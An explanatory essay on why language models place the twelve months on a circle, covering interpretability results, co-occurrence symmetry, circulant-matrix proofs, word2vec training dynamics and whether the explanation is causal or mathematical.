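# Symmetry explanations of learned representations: mathematical or causal?

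## What needs explaining when a model arranges the months in a circle?

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word by training on a very large body of text. It represents each word as a long list of numbers and does all its later calculations on such lists. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained models work internally, have found that the lists for related words often form orderly shapes. The months are the best-known case. If each month's list is treated as a point in space, the twelve points, viewed from the right angle, lie around a circle in calendar order, with December next to January.

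A model trained on text can arrange the months in a circle without being programmed to. The usual explanation appeals to a symmetry of the text, in which January appears near February about as often as November appears near December, and so on round the year. Both experiments and a mathematical proof support this account, which makes it hard to say what kind of explanation it is. It may be an ordinary causal explanation, in which the text shaped the model during training, or a mathematical one, in which a circle had to appear once a few conditions held, whatever the details of training. Philosophers have argued over the same distinction in physics and biology. The answer affects how far we can expect circles in models and data that nobody has examined.

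### Twelve points on a circle

A model represents a word as a list of numbers, or vector, called the word's embedding. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, uses 2,304 numbers per word. In the simplest models, each word has one fixed embedding. In a large language model, the numbers change as the word passes through successive stages, or layers, and they depend on the words that came before. Researchers therefore put each month into the same sentence and read the numbers at one chosen layer.

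Nobody can plot 2,304 dimensions, so they use principal component analysis. The method takes the twelve points, subtracts their average so that the cloud sits around zero, and finds the direction in which the points spread out most. That direction is the first principal component. The second is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. To project the points on two components is to keep only their positions along those two directions, much as a lamp throws the shadow of a wire model on a wall. In a perfect circle of radius $r$, month number $m$ lands at

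$$x = r\cos(2\pi m/12), \qquad y = r\sin(2\pi m/12),$$

so that each month sits 30 degrees further round than the one before. Nothing in the method guarantees such a picture. The months might have fallen along a line with January and December at opposite ends, or in a shapeless clump.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reported circles for both the months and the days of the week. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary, and grouped the entries that pointed in similar directions. In GPT-2, one group responded to days, another to months and another to years of the twentieth century. Among 1,000 groups, these three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a score for how hard a group is to split into simpler pieces. Days and months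 also formed rings in Mistral 7B. The ring usually appeared in the second and third components, because the first tracked how strongly the word registered, and Engels and colleagues suggest that the whole shape is closer to a cone.

Other teams have since found the circle in quite different systems. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found it in Gemma 2 2B and in word embeddings computed directly from counts in Wikipedia. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a small network to compress a record of which of 10,000 words occur in a stretch of text into 1,000 numbers. The months still formed a circle, even though the record contains no word order. Using only 17 million words of Wikipedia, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics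 Determine Embedding Geometry*, got a median step of 31 degrees per month, where a perfectly even circle would give 30. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) provides weaker evidence. Its decoder, built on sine waves, read weekdays and months accurately in every model tested, but because there are only seven weekdays, the decoder learns from six and is tested on the seventh.

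The circle is a simplification. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, added a third component to the Mistral plots and saw a loop that bends up and down, which is not visible in two dimensions. "May" is also a problem because it is a verb as well as a month. Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the main directions for their Wikipedia embeddings. In Gemma 2 2B, it was out of place when they gave the model the word alone, and the distortion faded when they put "The month of the year is" before it.

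It is also doubtful that the ring is continuous. Engels and colleagues noticed that the days and months cluster at the corners of a heptagon and a dodecagon, but they also found that "very late on Monday" moves the point for Monday a little towards Tuesday, which suggested a continuous ring. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this for weekdays in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly in the open model Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved a day's vector by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days lie 44 to 60 degrees apart, and an irrelevant phrase such as "very rainy" moved it about as much. When they moved an early layer's vector steadily round the ring, the model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. In natural web text, the vectors formed seven clusters with empty arcs between them. Nobody has yet run the same tests on the months, but it is safer to describe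 them as separate points, evenly spaced in calendar order, than as a continuous curve.

### Counting neighbours in text

The explanation on offer starts from co-occurrence, that is, from how often two words appear near each other. To measure it, a program runs through a body of text and notes every pair of words that stand within, say, sixteen words of each other, with more weight for closer pairs. Raw counts mislead, because common words stand near everything. The program therefore compares the share of pairs that consist of words $x$ and $y$, written $P_{xy}$, with the share that chance would produce if the two words fell independently, $P_xP_y$. Karkada and colleagues and Storan and colleagues both use the ratio

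$$M_{xy} = \frac{P_{xy}-P_xP_y}{\tfrac12\,(P_{xy}+P_xP_y)}.$$

The value is 0 when two words appear together exactly as often as chance predicts, 1 when they appear together three times as often as that, and −2 when they never do. The co-occurrence matrix is the table of these values for all pairs of words. For the months alone, it has twelve rows and twelve columns.

We can move every month forward by the same number of steps, with December wrapping round to January. There are twelve such shifts, counting the one that moves nothing. They form a group, the cyclic group of order twelve, because two shifts in a row amount to a single shift and every shift can be undone by one of the twelve. The months have cyclic symmetry if no shift changes the table. The value for January and February, for example, must then also be the value for February and March and for December and January. The table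 could otherwise hold 78 different values, since the order of the two words does not matter, but the symmetry reduces them to seven, one for each distance from zero to six months.

The requirement holds only roughly in real text. Storan and colleagues replaced each entry in the table for their Wikipedia extract with the average of all entries at the same distance, and these averages accounted for 87 per cent of the variation.

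### Two senses of "because"

Philosophers call the fact to be explained the explanandum, and the facts that explain it the explanans. If the street is wet because it rained, the wet street is the explanandum and the rain is the explanans. The common account of the months is that the representation is circular because the data are cyclic, so the circular representation is the explanandum and the cyclic data are the explanans. Storan and colleagues give nearly the same account when they say that the match between January–February and November–December "explains why language models embed the 12 months on a circle".

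These explanations are unclear because they mix verbs that describe causes with verbs that describe proofs. In the same paper, the symmetry "causes" the months' circles to emerge and "forces" the geometry in a parallel result on Bach's chords. Karkada and colleagues write that it "governs" the shapes, "drives" their formation, and is where they "originate". The premises of a proof force its conclusion, but they do not cause it in the way that rain causes a wet street.

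The philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account defines the causal sense precisely. As Millière and Buckner put it in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while all other variables in the system stay fixed. The relation has a direction, so changing Y does not change X. On this reading, the cyclic statistics cause the circle if altering the text, and nothing else, would alter the shape that training produces. The explanation would instead be mathematical if the circle followed by proof from certain conditions, so that no change to training that preserved those conditions could have prevented it.

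A person can accept Woodward's test for causes and still hold that some explanations, perhaps including the explanation of the months' circle, are non-causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* notes that interventionist models "need not deny that there are non-causal explanations".

Engels and colleagues tested whether the circle affects a model's answers. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Four months from January is", replaced the position on the circle that stood for one month with the position for another, and replaced the rest of the vector with its average. The answers changed accordingly, and in early layers the change had nearly the same effect as swapping the whole vector. This shows that the circle is a cause of what the model writes, but doesn't explain why the model arranges the months in a circle.

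Researchers also disagree about whether models use the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. The sum is ready by layer 18, but at the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, a circle becomes reliably detectable only from layers 22 to 25. This is compatible with evidence that the model uses the circle if the circle at the month word represents which month the prompt named and the addition happens by another route. GPT-2 also has the circle, but it solved 10 of 144 month problems where Llama 3 8B solved 143, which is another reason to separate the question of why the circle forms from the question of whether a model uses it.

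### Four things to explain

So far "the circle" has stood for several facts at once. At least four different questions hide behind the one sentence about cyclic data:

1. The theorem: why do the strongest modes of a matrix of a certain kind trace a circle?
2. The single model: why do the months form a circle in this model?
3. The pattern across models: why do differently built models all have such circles?
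4. The symmetry of the data: why are the statistics of text cyclic at all?

A mode, or eigenvector, of a matrix is a list of numbers, here one per month, that multiplication by the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips. The theorem applies equally to a table of fares between twelve stations on a ring line, if the fare depends only on the number of stops. Because the theorem is about matrices and doesn't involve text, models or training, intervening on any of these could not test it.

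Mistral 7B started with random weights, was trained on one body of text in one order, and ended up with the months in a ring at layer 8. An explanation of this one model's ring may well use the theorem, but it must also show that the model's embeddings are related in the right way to a table with the right symmetry, and the theorem cannot show that. Explaining why the months form a circle rather than a line takes less than explaining why they form this circle, at this layer, in these two components, and an explanation that works for one may be useless for the other.

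Explaining the pattern across models means explaining why the models agree. A complete record of every training run would explain each circle, but the match between them might still look like a coincidence. The match is more surprising the more the systems differ, and the evidence that they differ is weaker than the number of replications suggests. GPT-2, Mistral, Llama and Gemma share one basic design, the transformer. The plain word embeddings and Prieto and colleagues' small networks do not, but the main experiments on both used Wikipedia text. Modell and colleagues also saw the dates of the year form a rough loop in a text-embedding model sold by OpenAI, which widens the range somewhat.

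The symmetry of the data is a fact about what people write and does not depend on any language model. Karkada and colleagues' intuition is that if nothing else distinguishes the positions on a scale, none should be special, so only the distance between two positions should matter. This expectation can fail. On the scale of historical years, which does not wrap round, they found kinks in the embeddings at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about them.

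## What does cyclic symmetry in the data prove about the geometry?

Karkada and colleagues proved that if the co-occurrence matrix for the months has exact cyclic symmetry, embeddings that reproduce it must arrange the months in circles, and they derived the size of each circle from the matrix. The core of the proof is short and uses mathematics much older than language models. But the proof doesn't show that the calendar will be recognisable in the embeddings, because a perfectly cyclic matrix can also produce embeddings in which it isn't.

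### From distances to a matrix

Write $R_{xy}=P_{xy}/(P_xP_y)$ for the ratio of actual to chance co-occurrence. The formula for an entry of the co-occurrence matrix then becomes

$$M_{xy} = \frac{2\,(R_{xy}-1)}{R_{xy}+1}.$$

Each entry therefore depends only on the ratio and increases with it. Linguists have long used the logarithm of $R_{xy}$, called pointwise mutual information, for the same purpose. The two measures nearly agree for modest ratios. For example, a pair that appears together twice as often as chance predicts has an $M_{xy}$ of 0.67 and a pointwise mutual information of 0.69. But the logarithm falls to minus infinity for words that never appear together, whereas $M_{xy}$ stops at −2, which makes the matrix much easier to approximate.

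Karkada and colleagues assume that the ratio for two months depends only on how far apart they are around the year. The matrix entry then also depends only on that distance, and the seven remaining values, from $C(0)$ for a month with itself to $C(6)$ for months half a year apart, are the kernel. Writers can still mention some months far more often than others, because the frequencies of the single words cancel out of the ratio.

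The January row of the matrix is then $C(0), C(1), C(2)$ and so on up to $C(6)$, and back down to $C(1)$ for December. Each later row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant. A matrix over the months is circulant exactly when it has cyclic symmetry.

### Why the modes are waves

A mode's eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix stretches, shrinks or flips that mode. Finding the modes of a matrix usually takes a computer, but we can write down the modes of a circulant matrix without knowing any of its entries.

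Take a cosine wave that completes $k$ full swings in the year, so that month $m$ has the number $\cos(2\pi km/12)$. Multiplying by the matrix replaces each month's number with a weighted sum of all twelve, in which the weight of the month $d$ steps ahead is $C(d)$. (For $d$ above 6, the shorter way round the year counts.) The new number for month $m$ is

$$\sum_{d=0}^{11} C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi k(m+d)}{12} = \cos\frac{2\pi km}{12}\sum_{d=0}^{11} C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi kd}{12} \;-\; \sin\frac{2\pi km}{12}\sum_{d=0}^{11} C(d)\sin\frac{2\pi kd}{12}.$$

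The last sum is zero. The month $d$ steps ahead and the month $d$ steps behind have the same weight, but their sines have opposite signs, so they cancel. What remains is the original wave multiplied by

$$c_k=\sum_{d=0}^{11} C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi kd}{12},$$

which doesn't depend on the month. The wave is therefore a mode, and $c_k$ is its eigenvalue. The numbers $c_k$ are the Fourier coefficients of the kernel, which measure how much of each wave the kernel contains.

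The same calculation with a sine wave gives the same $c_k$, so the modes come in pairs with equal eigenvalues. For example, the once-a-year waves that peak in January and in April differ only by a shift of three months. Shifting the months leaves the matrix unchanged, so it must stretch both waves equally.

Twelve months have twelve independent modes. Ten of them form five pairs, with $k$ from 1 to 5. The other two are a constant mode, in which every month has the same number, and an alternating mode ($k=6$), in which the number switches sign from one month to the next. Principal component analysis subtracts the average embedding, which removes the constant mode and leaves the others unchanged.

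The step from modes to points uses a result about training. In the simplest word-embedding models, the dot product of two words' embeddings (multiply the lists entry by entry and add up) approximates the words' entry in the co-occurrence matrix, and a word's coordinates are its values in the strongest modes, each multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue. Each pair of equal modes then puts month $m$ at

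$$\bigl(r_k\cos(2\pi km/12),\; r_k\sin(2\pi km/12)\bigr),\qquad r_k=\sqrt{c_k/6}.$$

This is a circle whose radius comes from the kernel's Fourier coefficient. With $k=1$, successive months lie 30 degrees apart, in calendar order. With $k=2$, they lie 60 degrees apart and go round twice, so January and July land on the same point. With $k=5$, all twelve points are distinct again, but successive months lie 150 degrees apart, so the points are no longer in calendar order around the circle. The full embedding contains all these circles, in planes at right angles to each other. Storan and colleagues derived the same formula from group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, which lets them treat symmetries other than a simple cycle.

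The dot product of two points on the circle with number $k$ is $r_k^2\cos(2\pi kd/12)$, where $d$ is the number of months between them. The sum of these dot products over all the circles, plus the alternating mode and a constant, must equal $C(d)$. So the embedding is a decomposition of the kernel into waves, with one circle for each sine and cosine pair. We need to assume nothing about time or seasons except that the kernel depends on distance around a ring of twelve.

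### Predictions for the months

To predict the radii, one has to know the kernel. In Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence between months falls off roughly exponentially with distance. If each extra month multiplies it by a factor $q$, and one adds the contributions of the nearest January, the following January, the previous one and so on, the eigenvalues are proportional to

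$$\frac{1-q^2}{1-2q\cos(2\pi k/12)+q^2}.$$

As $k$ grows from 1 to 6, the cosine falls and the denominator rises, so slower waves always have larger eigenvalues. For example, with $q=0.6$, the eigenvalues for $k=1$ to 6 are 2.00, 0.84, 0.47, 0.33, 0.27 and 0.25. The once-round circle is the largest and appears in the first two principal components, but it accounts for only about half of the total spread of the twelve points. The faster waves account for the rest.

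The faster waves explain a bend in the circle that a flat plot doesn't show. If the third component is one of the twice-round waves, the circle rises and falls twice as it goes round, which gives it the shape of a saddle. Modell and colleagues had seen such a bend in Mistral 7B, and Karkada and colleagues found it in their own embeddings. Karkada and colleagues also treated dates such as "January 1" as single words, which gave 365 points instead of twelve. Plotting any two components against each other produced looping figures of the kind the theory predicts, called Lissajous curves, which appear when the two axes follow waves of different frequencies.

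For their main comparison, Karkada and colleagues estimated the exponential kernel's one free parameter from 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia and drew the curve that the theory predicts. They compared it with the word embeddings for the same text and with the internal vectors of Gemma 2 2B. All three show the months in a ring, in order. The match with Gemma is more impressive, since Google trained that model by a different method and the researchers fitted nothing to its vectors.

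The match with the Wikipedia embeddings can't show that training produces the predicted embeddings, because the method assumes it. Karkada and colleagues computed the modes of the co-occurrence matrix directly instead of running a training algorithm, relying on an earlier proof that training would give nearly the same answer. Storan and colleagues did the same. These comparisons can still show that real text is symmetric enough for the theory and that its kernel has the right shape.

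Storan and colleagues do measure the fit numerically. They averaged the entries of their matrix at each distance, computed the ideal circles from the averages, and compared these with the embeddings from the unaveraged matrix in the first four components. Their score is the cosine of the angle between each month's predicted and actual positions, where 1 is perfect. It averaged 0.96, against 0.35 when they shuffled the months' labels. In the plane where the months go round twice, the median step was 66 degrees per month, compared with 60 in theory.

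Two discrepancies remain. The exponential kernel fits the months' matrix well except on the diagonal, where each month meets itself. Karkada and colleagues point out that changing all the diagonal entries by the same amount adds the same number to every eigenvalue, so the waves remain the modes and keep their order. (It does alter the ratios between the radii.)

The theory also gets the overall size of the embeddings wrong, because the simplest version of its proof takes the square root of each eigenvalue and so assumes that none is negative. In the full Wikipedia matrix of 25,000 words, about as many modes have negative eigenvalues as positive ones. Common embedding algorithms handle the negative ones by learning two vectors per word, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour of other words. The vectors for the words themselves then reproduce a matrix in which every negative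 eigenvalue has become positive.

The precise theorem therefore requires the months' part of this altered matrix to be cyclic, and the altered matrix depends on all 25,000 words, not only the months. Karkada and colleagues checked that the months' part is close to circulant both before and after the alteration, but they took the kernel for their predictions from the original matrix, which is easier to measure. This is why the predicted relative sizes of the waves match the data but the absolute sizes usually don't.

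### Years, which do not wrap round

Co-occurrence between historical years also falls off roughly exponentially, but the years don't wrap around from 2020 to 1700. The first and last years have neighbours on only one side, so the rows of the matrix are no longer shifted copies of each other and the circulant argument fails at the ends.

Karkada and colleagues solved this case differently. They replaced the separate years with a continuous line from −1 to 1 and used a property of the exponential function to turn the search for modes into the equation for a simple oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. The solutions are still sines and cosines, but the ends of the line determine the possible frequencies. A wave on a ring has to fit a whole number of times, whereas the frequencies on the line are not whole numbers. The modes also do not come in equal pairs, because no shift turns a sine into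 a cosine.

Suppose the co-occurrence falls by a factor of $e$ over half the range. The first mode then completes about 0.65 of a wave and the second about 1.05. The first mode orders the years from early to late, except for a slight turn back near the ends, and the second separates the middle of the range from both ends. Together they bend the years into a horseshoe. The embeddings for 1700 to 2020 have this open shape in both the Wikipedia vectors and Gemma 2 2B, and the choice of first and last year makes little difference.

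The year vectors depart from the curve in places, such as the kinks at the two world wars. Gemma 2 2B also has a departure unrelated to history, because it tokenizes each digit of a year separately, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar vectors.

Months and years have kernels of nearly the same form, and the main difference is that months wrap around. The theory predicts a closed curve for months and an open one for years, and both appear. Together, these results are better evidence for the symmetry account than either shape alone, because a vaguer claim, such as that models place related words near each other, would not explain why only the months form a closed curve.

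### Four seasons and three kernels

The formula for the radii leaves a gap that the months conceal. Cyclic symmetry makes the waves modes of the matrix, but it doesn't determine which wave is strongest. A smaller cycle makes this easy to check by hand. Take the four seasons in the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, and let each season have a similarity of 1 with itself, $a$ with its two neighbours and $b$ with the opposite season:

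$$\begin{pmatrix}1&a&b&a\\ a&1&a&b\\ b&a&1&a\\ a&b&a&1\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has cyclic symmetry for any $a$ and $b$, so its modes are always the same four lists: the constant $(1,1,1,1)$, the once-round pair $(1,0,-1,0)$ and $(0,1,0,-1)$, and the alternating list $(1,-1,1,-1)$. Multiplying the winter row by $(1,0,-1,0)$ gives the once-round pair's eigenvalue, $1-b$, and multiplying it by the alternating list gives that list's eigenvalue, $1-2a+b$. Subtracting the average removes the constant mode.

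| Kernel | Neighbour $a$ | Opposite $b$ | Once-round pair | Alternating mode | Shape of the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.2 | Nearly flat square in calendar order |
| Flat | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | Regular tetrahedron |
| Rising | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.1 | Two pairs of opposite seasons |

With the falling kernel, the seasons form a circle, as the months do. The two once-round modes account for 89 per cent of the spread, and the first two principal components show the seasons evenly spaced in calendar order at a radius of 0.63. The alternating mode places winter and summer 0.22 above this plane and spring and autumn 0.22 below it.

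With the flat kernel, the three remaining modes are equally strong. Every season is equally far from every other, so the four points are the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Principal component analysis still returns two components, but the software's choice is arbitrary because any other two directions would fit the data equally well. A tetrahedron looks like a square from the right angle, so the plot could show the seasons on a circle in calendar order. But there are three such views, one for each way of ordering four things around a ring, and nothing favours the calendar order over the other two. The flat kernel has cyclic symmetry, but it has many other symmetries too, since reordering the seasons in any way leaves the matrix unchanged.

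The rising kernel would suit text that constantly mentions summer and winter together, such as writing about the Olympic Games. The alternating mode is now the strongest, so the first component separates winter and summer from spring and autumn. The second component comes from the once-round pair, and since the pair's two waves are equally strong, it may be any mixture of them. Some mixtures put two seasons at the same point. An even mixture produces a rectangle, but the order around it is winter, spring, autumn, summer, which isn't the order of the year.

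The once-round circle still exists under the rising kernel, in the second and third components, with a radius of 0.5. A more extreme kernel removes it. If $b$ is 1, winter is as similar to summer as it is to itself, the once-round pair has eigenvalue $1-b=0$, and the four seasons collapse into two points, although the matrix is still exactly cyclically symmetric. Cyclic symmetry thus fixes the shapes that the modes can have, but not their order, and it doesn't guarantee that a particular mode appears in the embedding.

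In this small example, the once-round pair leads exactly when $a$ is larger than $b$. The similarity of a season with itself doesn't matter, since it adds equally to every eigenvalue. With twelve months the rule is more complicated, but the study of a different problem provides a simple sufficient condition.

### What has to hold for a visible circle

Archaeologists used to date graves by comparing the objects found in them, assuming that graves with many kinds of object in common were close in time. Recovering an order from such pairwise similarities is called seriation, and the order is sometimes a ring, as it is for fragments of a bacterium's circular genome. In *Reconstructing Latent Orderings by Spectral Clustering*, a paper on seriation, Recanati, Kerdreux and d'Aspremont (2018) proved that if the entries of a circulant matrix never increase with distance around the ring, no wave is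 stronger than the one that goes round the ring once.

In the proof, each eigenvalue $c_k$ is a sum of kernel values multiplied by cosines. For the once-round wave, the cosines fall steadily with distance, so the largest kernel values are multiplied by the largest cosines. For a faster wave, roughly the same cosines come in a different order, so they match the kernel less well. Eigenvalues can still tie, as the flat kernel shows.

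The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the months' kernel were a single cosine wave plus a small alternating term, $\cos(2\pi d/12)+0.1\times(-1)^d$. Months six apart would be slightly more similar than months five apart, but the two modes that go around the circle once would each have an eigenvalue of 6, compared with 1.2 for the alternating mode.

Putting these results together, a set of words whose meanings form a cycle will yield a visible circle in the right order if four conditions hold:

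- **(a) Symmetry.** The words' co-occurrence statistics are cyclically symmetric, at least nearly.
- **(b) Order of the modes.** The kernel makes the once-round wave the strongest.
- **(c) Training.** Training yields embeddings built from the leading modes of the co-occurrence matrix.
- **(d) Room.** The embedding has enough dimensions to hold those modes, or enough other words share the same cycle.

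The step from these four conditions to the circle is mathematical. It requires no further facts about the text or the model, and it applies to the fragments of a circular genome as well as to the months. The conditions themselves are facts about the world, although mathematics contributes to each in a different way.

Condition (a) is a fact about what people write, and it holds only approximately. Exact symmetry would make the eigenvalues in each pair equal. In their small Wikipedia extract, Storan and colleagues measured 2.17 and 1.59 for the once-round pair, and 0.88 and 0.76 for the twice-round pair. Given the once-round values, the months should lie on an ellipse about 17 per cent longer than it is wide. Symmetry also depends on what one counts as a word. The string "may" occurred 19,115 times, about six times as often as a typical month, because most were the verb. Keeping only the occurrences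 next to a number or another month left 3,129 and raised the agreement between predicted and actual positions from 0.90 to 0.96.

Recanati and colleagues use a standard theorem, due to Davis and Kahan, to bound the effect of a small departure from symmetry. The distortion of the circle is at most the size of the departure divided by a gap between eigenvalues. A moderate departure does little harm when the wanted modes are well separated from the others, but even a tiny one can rotate the leading plane to a quite different view when they nearly tie with another mode. How nearly symmetric the data must be for condition (a) therefore depends on how wide a margin the kernel has in satisfying condition (b). For the months the margin is reasonable, because the weaker once-round mode, at 1.59, is well above the next mode, at 0.88.

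Condition (b) is partly mathematical and partly empirical. Given a kernel, one can calculate whether the once-round wave leads, and the theorem about kernels that never rise often makes the calculation unnecessary. Co-occurrence between months does fall with distance in English prose, but that is an empirical fact that could have been otherwise. Karkada and colleagues obtain the right order of modes for the months from the exponential kernel, not from the symmetry. They also prove that a simple linear formula can recover a word's position on the cycle from the first few components, with an error that shrinks as components are added, but this proof explicitly assumes that slower waves have larger eigenvalues.

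Whether condition (c) is mathematical depends on the model. For simple word embeddings, it follows from a proof about a training algorithm, so the only empirical question is whether that kind of algorithm was used. No such proof covers large language models. Storan and colleagues concede that applying their theorems to a language model's internal vectors rests on an empirical premise. The resemblance between Gemma 2 2B's vectors and the predicted curve is evidence for that premise.

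Condition (d) depends on the size of the model and the rest of its vocabulary. The theorem of Karkada and colleagues requires at least as many dimensions as the full co-occurrence matrix has modes with non-zero eigenvalues. A vocabulary of 25,000 words can require thousands of dimensions, and practical models have too few. Gemma 2 2B, for example, has 2,304 dimensions for a vocabulary of 256,000 words and word fragments. An embedding with too few dimensions keeps only the strongest modes of the whole matrix, so it keeps the modes for the twelve months only if they are strong enough relative to the modes for everything else that words have in common.

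The months form a circle in the leading modes because many other words also vary with the season. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while the reverse holds for "beach". Karkada and colleagues modelled a vocabulary in which many words are each most common at a particular time of year, and showed that the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of such words. With enough of them, the seasonal modes have some of the largest eigenvalues in the whole matrix. The circle then no longer depends on how often the months appear near one another, which is why it survived when the researchers removed that information from the matrix.

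## What do experiments on training show about the causes of the circle?

Of the four conditions for a visible circle, condition (c) concerns training, which starts from random numbers and changes them a little at a time in response to text. If the explanation of the circle is causal, we should be able to trace how the circle forms during training, and to change the result by changing the text or the training procedure. Experiments on finished models, such as those of Gupta and colleagues on the weekdays, can't settle whether the explanation is causal, because they show what a ring does but not what produced it.

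### How training builds one wave after another

Researchers understand this process best for word2vec, a word-embedding algorithm from 2013. Word2vec goes through a text and, whenever two words appear near each other, changes their vectors slightly to raise their dot product. It also picks random pairs of words and changes their vectors to lower their dot product. Each change reduces the loss, a number that measures how badly the vectors distinguish real neighbours from random pairs. This method, called gradient descent, reduces a loss by many small steps, each in the direction that lowers it fastest.

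If word2vec's vectors had enough entries, the dot product of two words' vectors would end up equal to the words' pointwise mutual information, up to the algorithm's weighting of pairs. In practice the vectors have too few entries, so word2vec can only approximate these values, and for a long time nobody knew which approximation it found. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) answered this question for a close relative of word2vec in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*. The later work on months relies on their proof.

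They simplified the algorithm in a few ways. They used one vector per word instead of two. They replaced the loss with a polynomial that is accurate while dot products are small, and they weighted the pairs of words so that common words do not dominate. For a pair with dot product $u$ and co-occurrence entry $M$, the loss then becomes

$$\frac{u^2}{4}-\frac{M}{2}\,u \;=\; \frac14\,(u-M)^2 - \frac{M^2}{4}.$$

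The last term doesn't depend on the vectors, so training amounts to making each dot product as close as possible to the corresponding entry of $M$. The formula for $M$ in the first section therefore follows from the loss. An old theorem about approximating matrices shows that the best solution is the one already described, built from the strongest positive modes.

That describes where training should end, and the paper also describes how it gets there. Suppose the embeddings already line up with the modes. Each mode then grows independently of the others. If $p$ is the strength of a mode in the embeddings (the total squared size of the words' coordinates along it) and $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue, the solution obeys

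$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p\,(\lambda-p).$$

Each mode's strength follows the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing in a limited habitat. The strength rises exponentially at first and then levels off at $\lambda$. Starting from a tiny value $p_0$, it reaches half its final size at about $t=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\lambda}{p_0}$, so modes with larger $\lambda$ appear earlier.

We can apply this to the months by treating them as the whole vocabulary. With the exponential kernel and $q=0.6$, the once-round waves have eigenvalue 2.00 and the twice-round waves 0.84. Starting from a strength of 0.0001, the once-round pair reaches half its final strength at time 5.0 and the twice-round pair at 10.8. At time 7.5, the once-round pair has 99 per cent of its final strength and the twice-round pair has 6 per cent. If training stopped then, the months would lie on an almost flat circle,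 without the saddle-shaped bend.

Small departures from symmetry distort the circle more during training than after it. The unequal eigenvalues that Storan and colleagues measured for the once-round pair (2.17 and 1.59) stretch the finished circle only a little, but the stronger wave also starts growing sooner. At time 5, the same formula gives an ellipse two and a half times as long as it is wide, so the months should lie almost along a line at some stage of training. Comparing finished embeddings couldn't test this prediction.

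In real training, the embeddings don't start out aligned with the modes. Karkada, Simon and colleagues argue that if the random starting values are small enough, the embeddings turn towards the strongest modes while they are still tiny, and the equation applies from then on. The argument isn't fully rigorous, because it drops some small terms that the paper only conjectures can be bounded. Rotating all the embeddings together leaves every dot product unchanged, so the loss doesn't favour any orientation. In this model, the random start therefore sets which directions in the embedding space the circle occupies, although the text determines its shape.

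The researchers trained both word2vec and their simplified version on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 and 200 numbers per word. The modes grew at about the predicted times, although the experiment used random batches of text and larger initial values than the theory assumes. The modes of word2vec mixed a little as they grew. The simplified version solved 65.1 per cent of a standard set of word analogies (man is to woman as king is to what?), compared with 68.0 per cent for word2vec. Computing the modes of the matrix $M$ directly gave 66.3 per cent, whereas the same computation on pointwise mutual information gave 8.4 per cent. These tests concerned topics and analogies rather than months, so the causal explanation for the months combines this proof with the later measurements of the months' statistics.

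The result has gaps, because nobody knows which approximation training finds when the weights on word pairs are arbitrary. The order in which modes appear also depends on the loss. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) studied a simplified model of predicting the next word and found that one way of weighting its loss made all the modes grow at the same time. A circle could still form under that loss, but it would form differently. There is also no such equation for a transformer. However, Karkada and colleagues' 2026 paper on symmetry cites evidence that language models learn simple pairwise statistics before more complicated patterns, which makes a similar process plausible early in their training.

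### Deleting the months' co-occurrences

One way to test the causal claim is to remove the months' co-occurrences and see whether the circle disappears. Karkada and colleagues did this with their Wikipedia matrix of 25,000 words. For every pair of months, they replaced the actual co-occurrence probability with the one expected by chance, which sets all 144 entries in the months' part of the matrix to zero. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 numbers per word. The months still formed a circle in calendar order (with "May" again left out of the main directions), and the dot products between the months were close to the values they had deleted.

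The deletion preserves the cyclic symmetry, because a block of zeros is itself cyclically symmetric, but it flattens the kernel, removing the difference between near and distant months. The simplest version of the theory, in which dot products reproduce the matrix entries exactly, would therefore predict no circle. But 1,000 dimensions hold only the strongest modes of the whole matrix, which include the seasonal waves.

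The paper's abstract gives removing all sentences that mention two months as an example of such a change, but the experiment altered the table, not the text. Removing sentences would also change how often "December" appears with "ski", "snow" and every other word in those sentences, while the experiment changed only 144 numbers in the table. An interventionist should prefer the table edit because it changes one variable at a time. Its weakness is that nobody trained a model on altered text.

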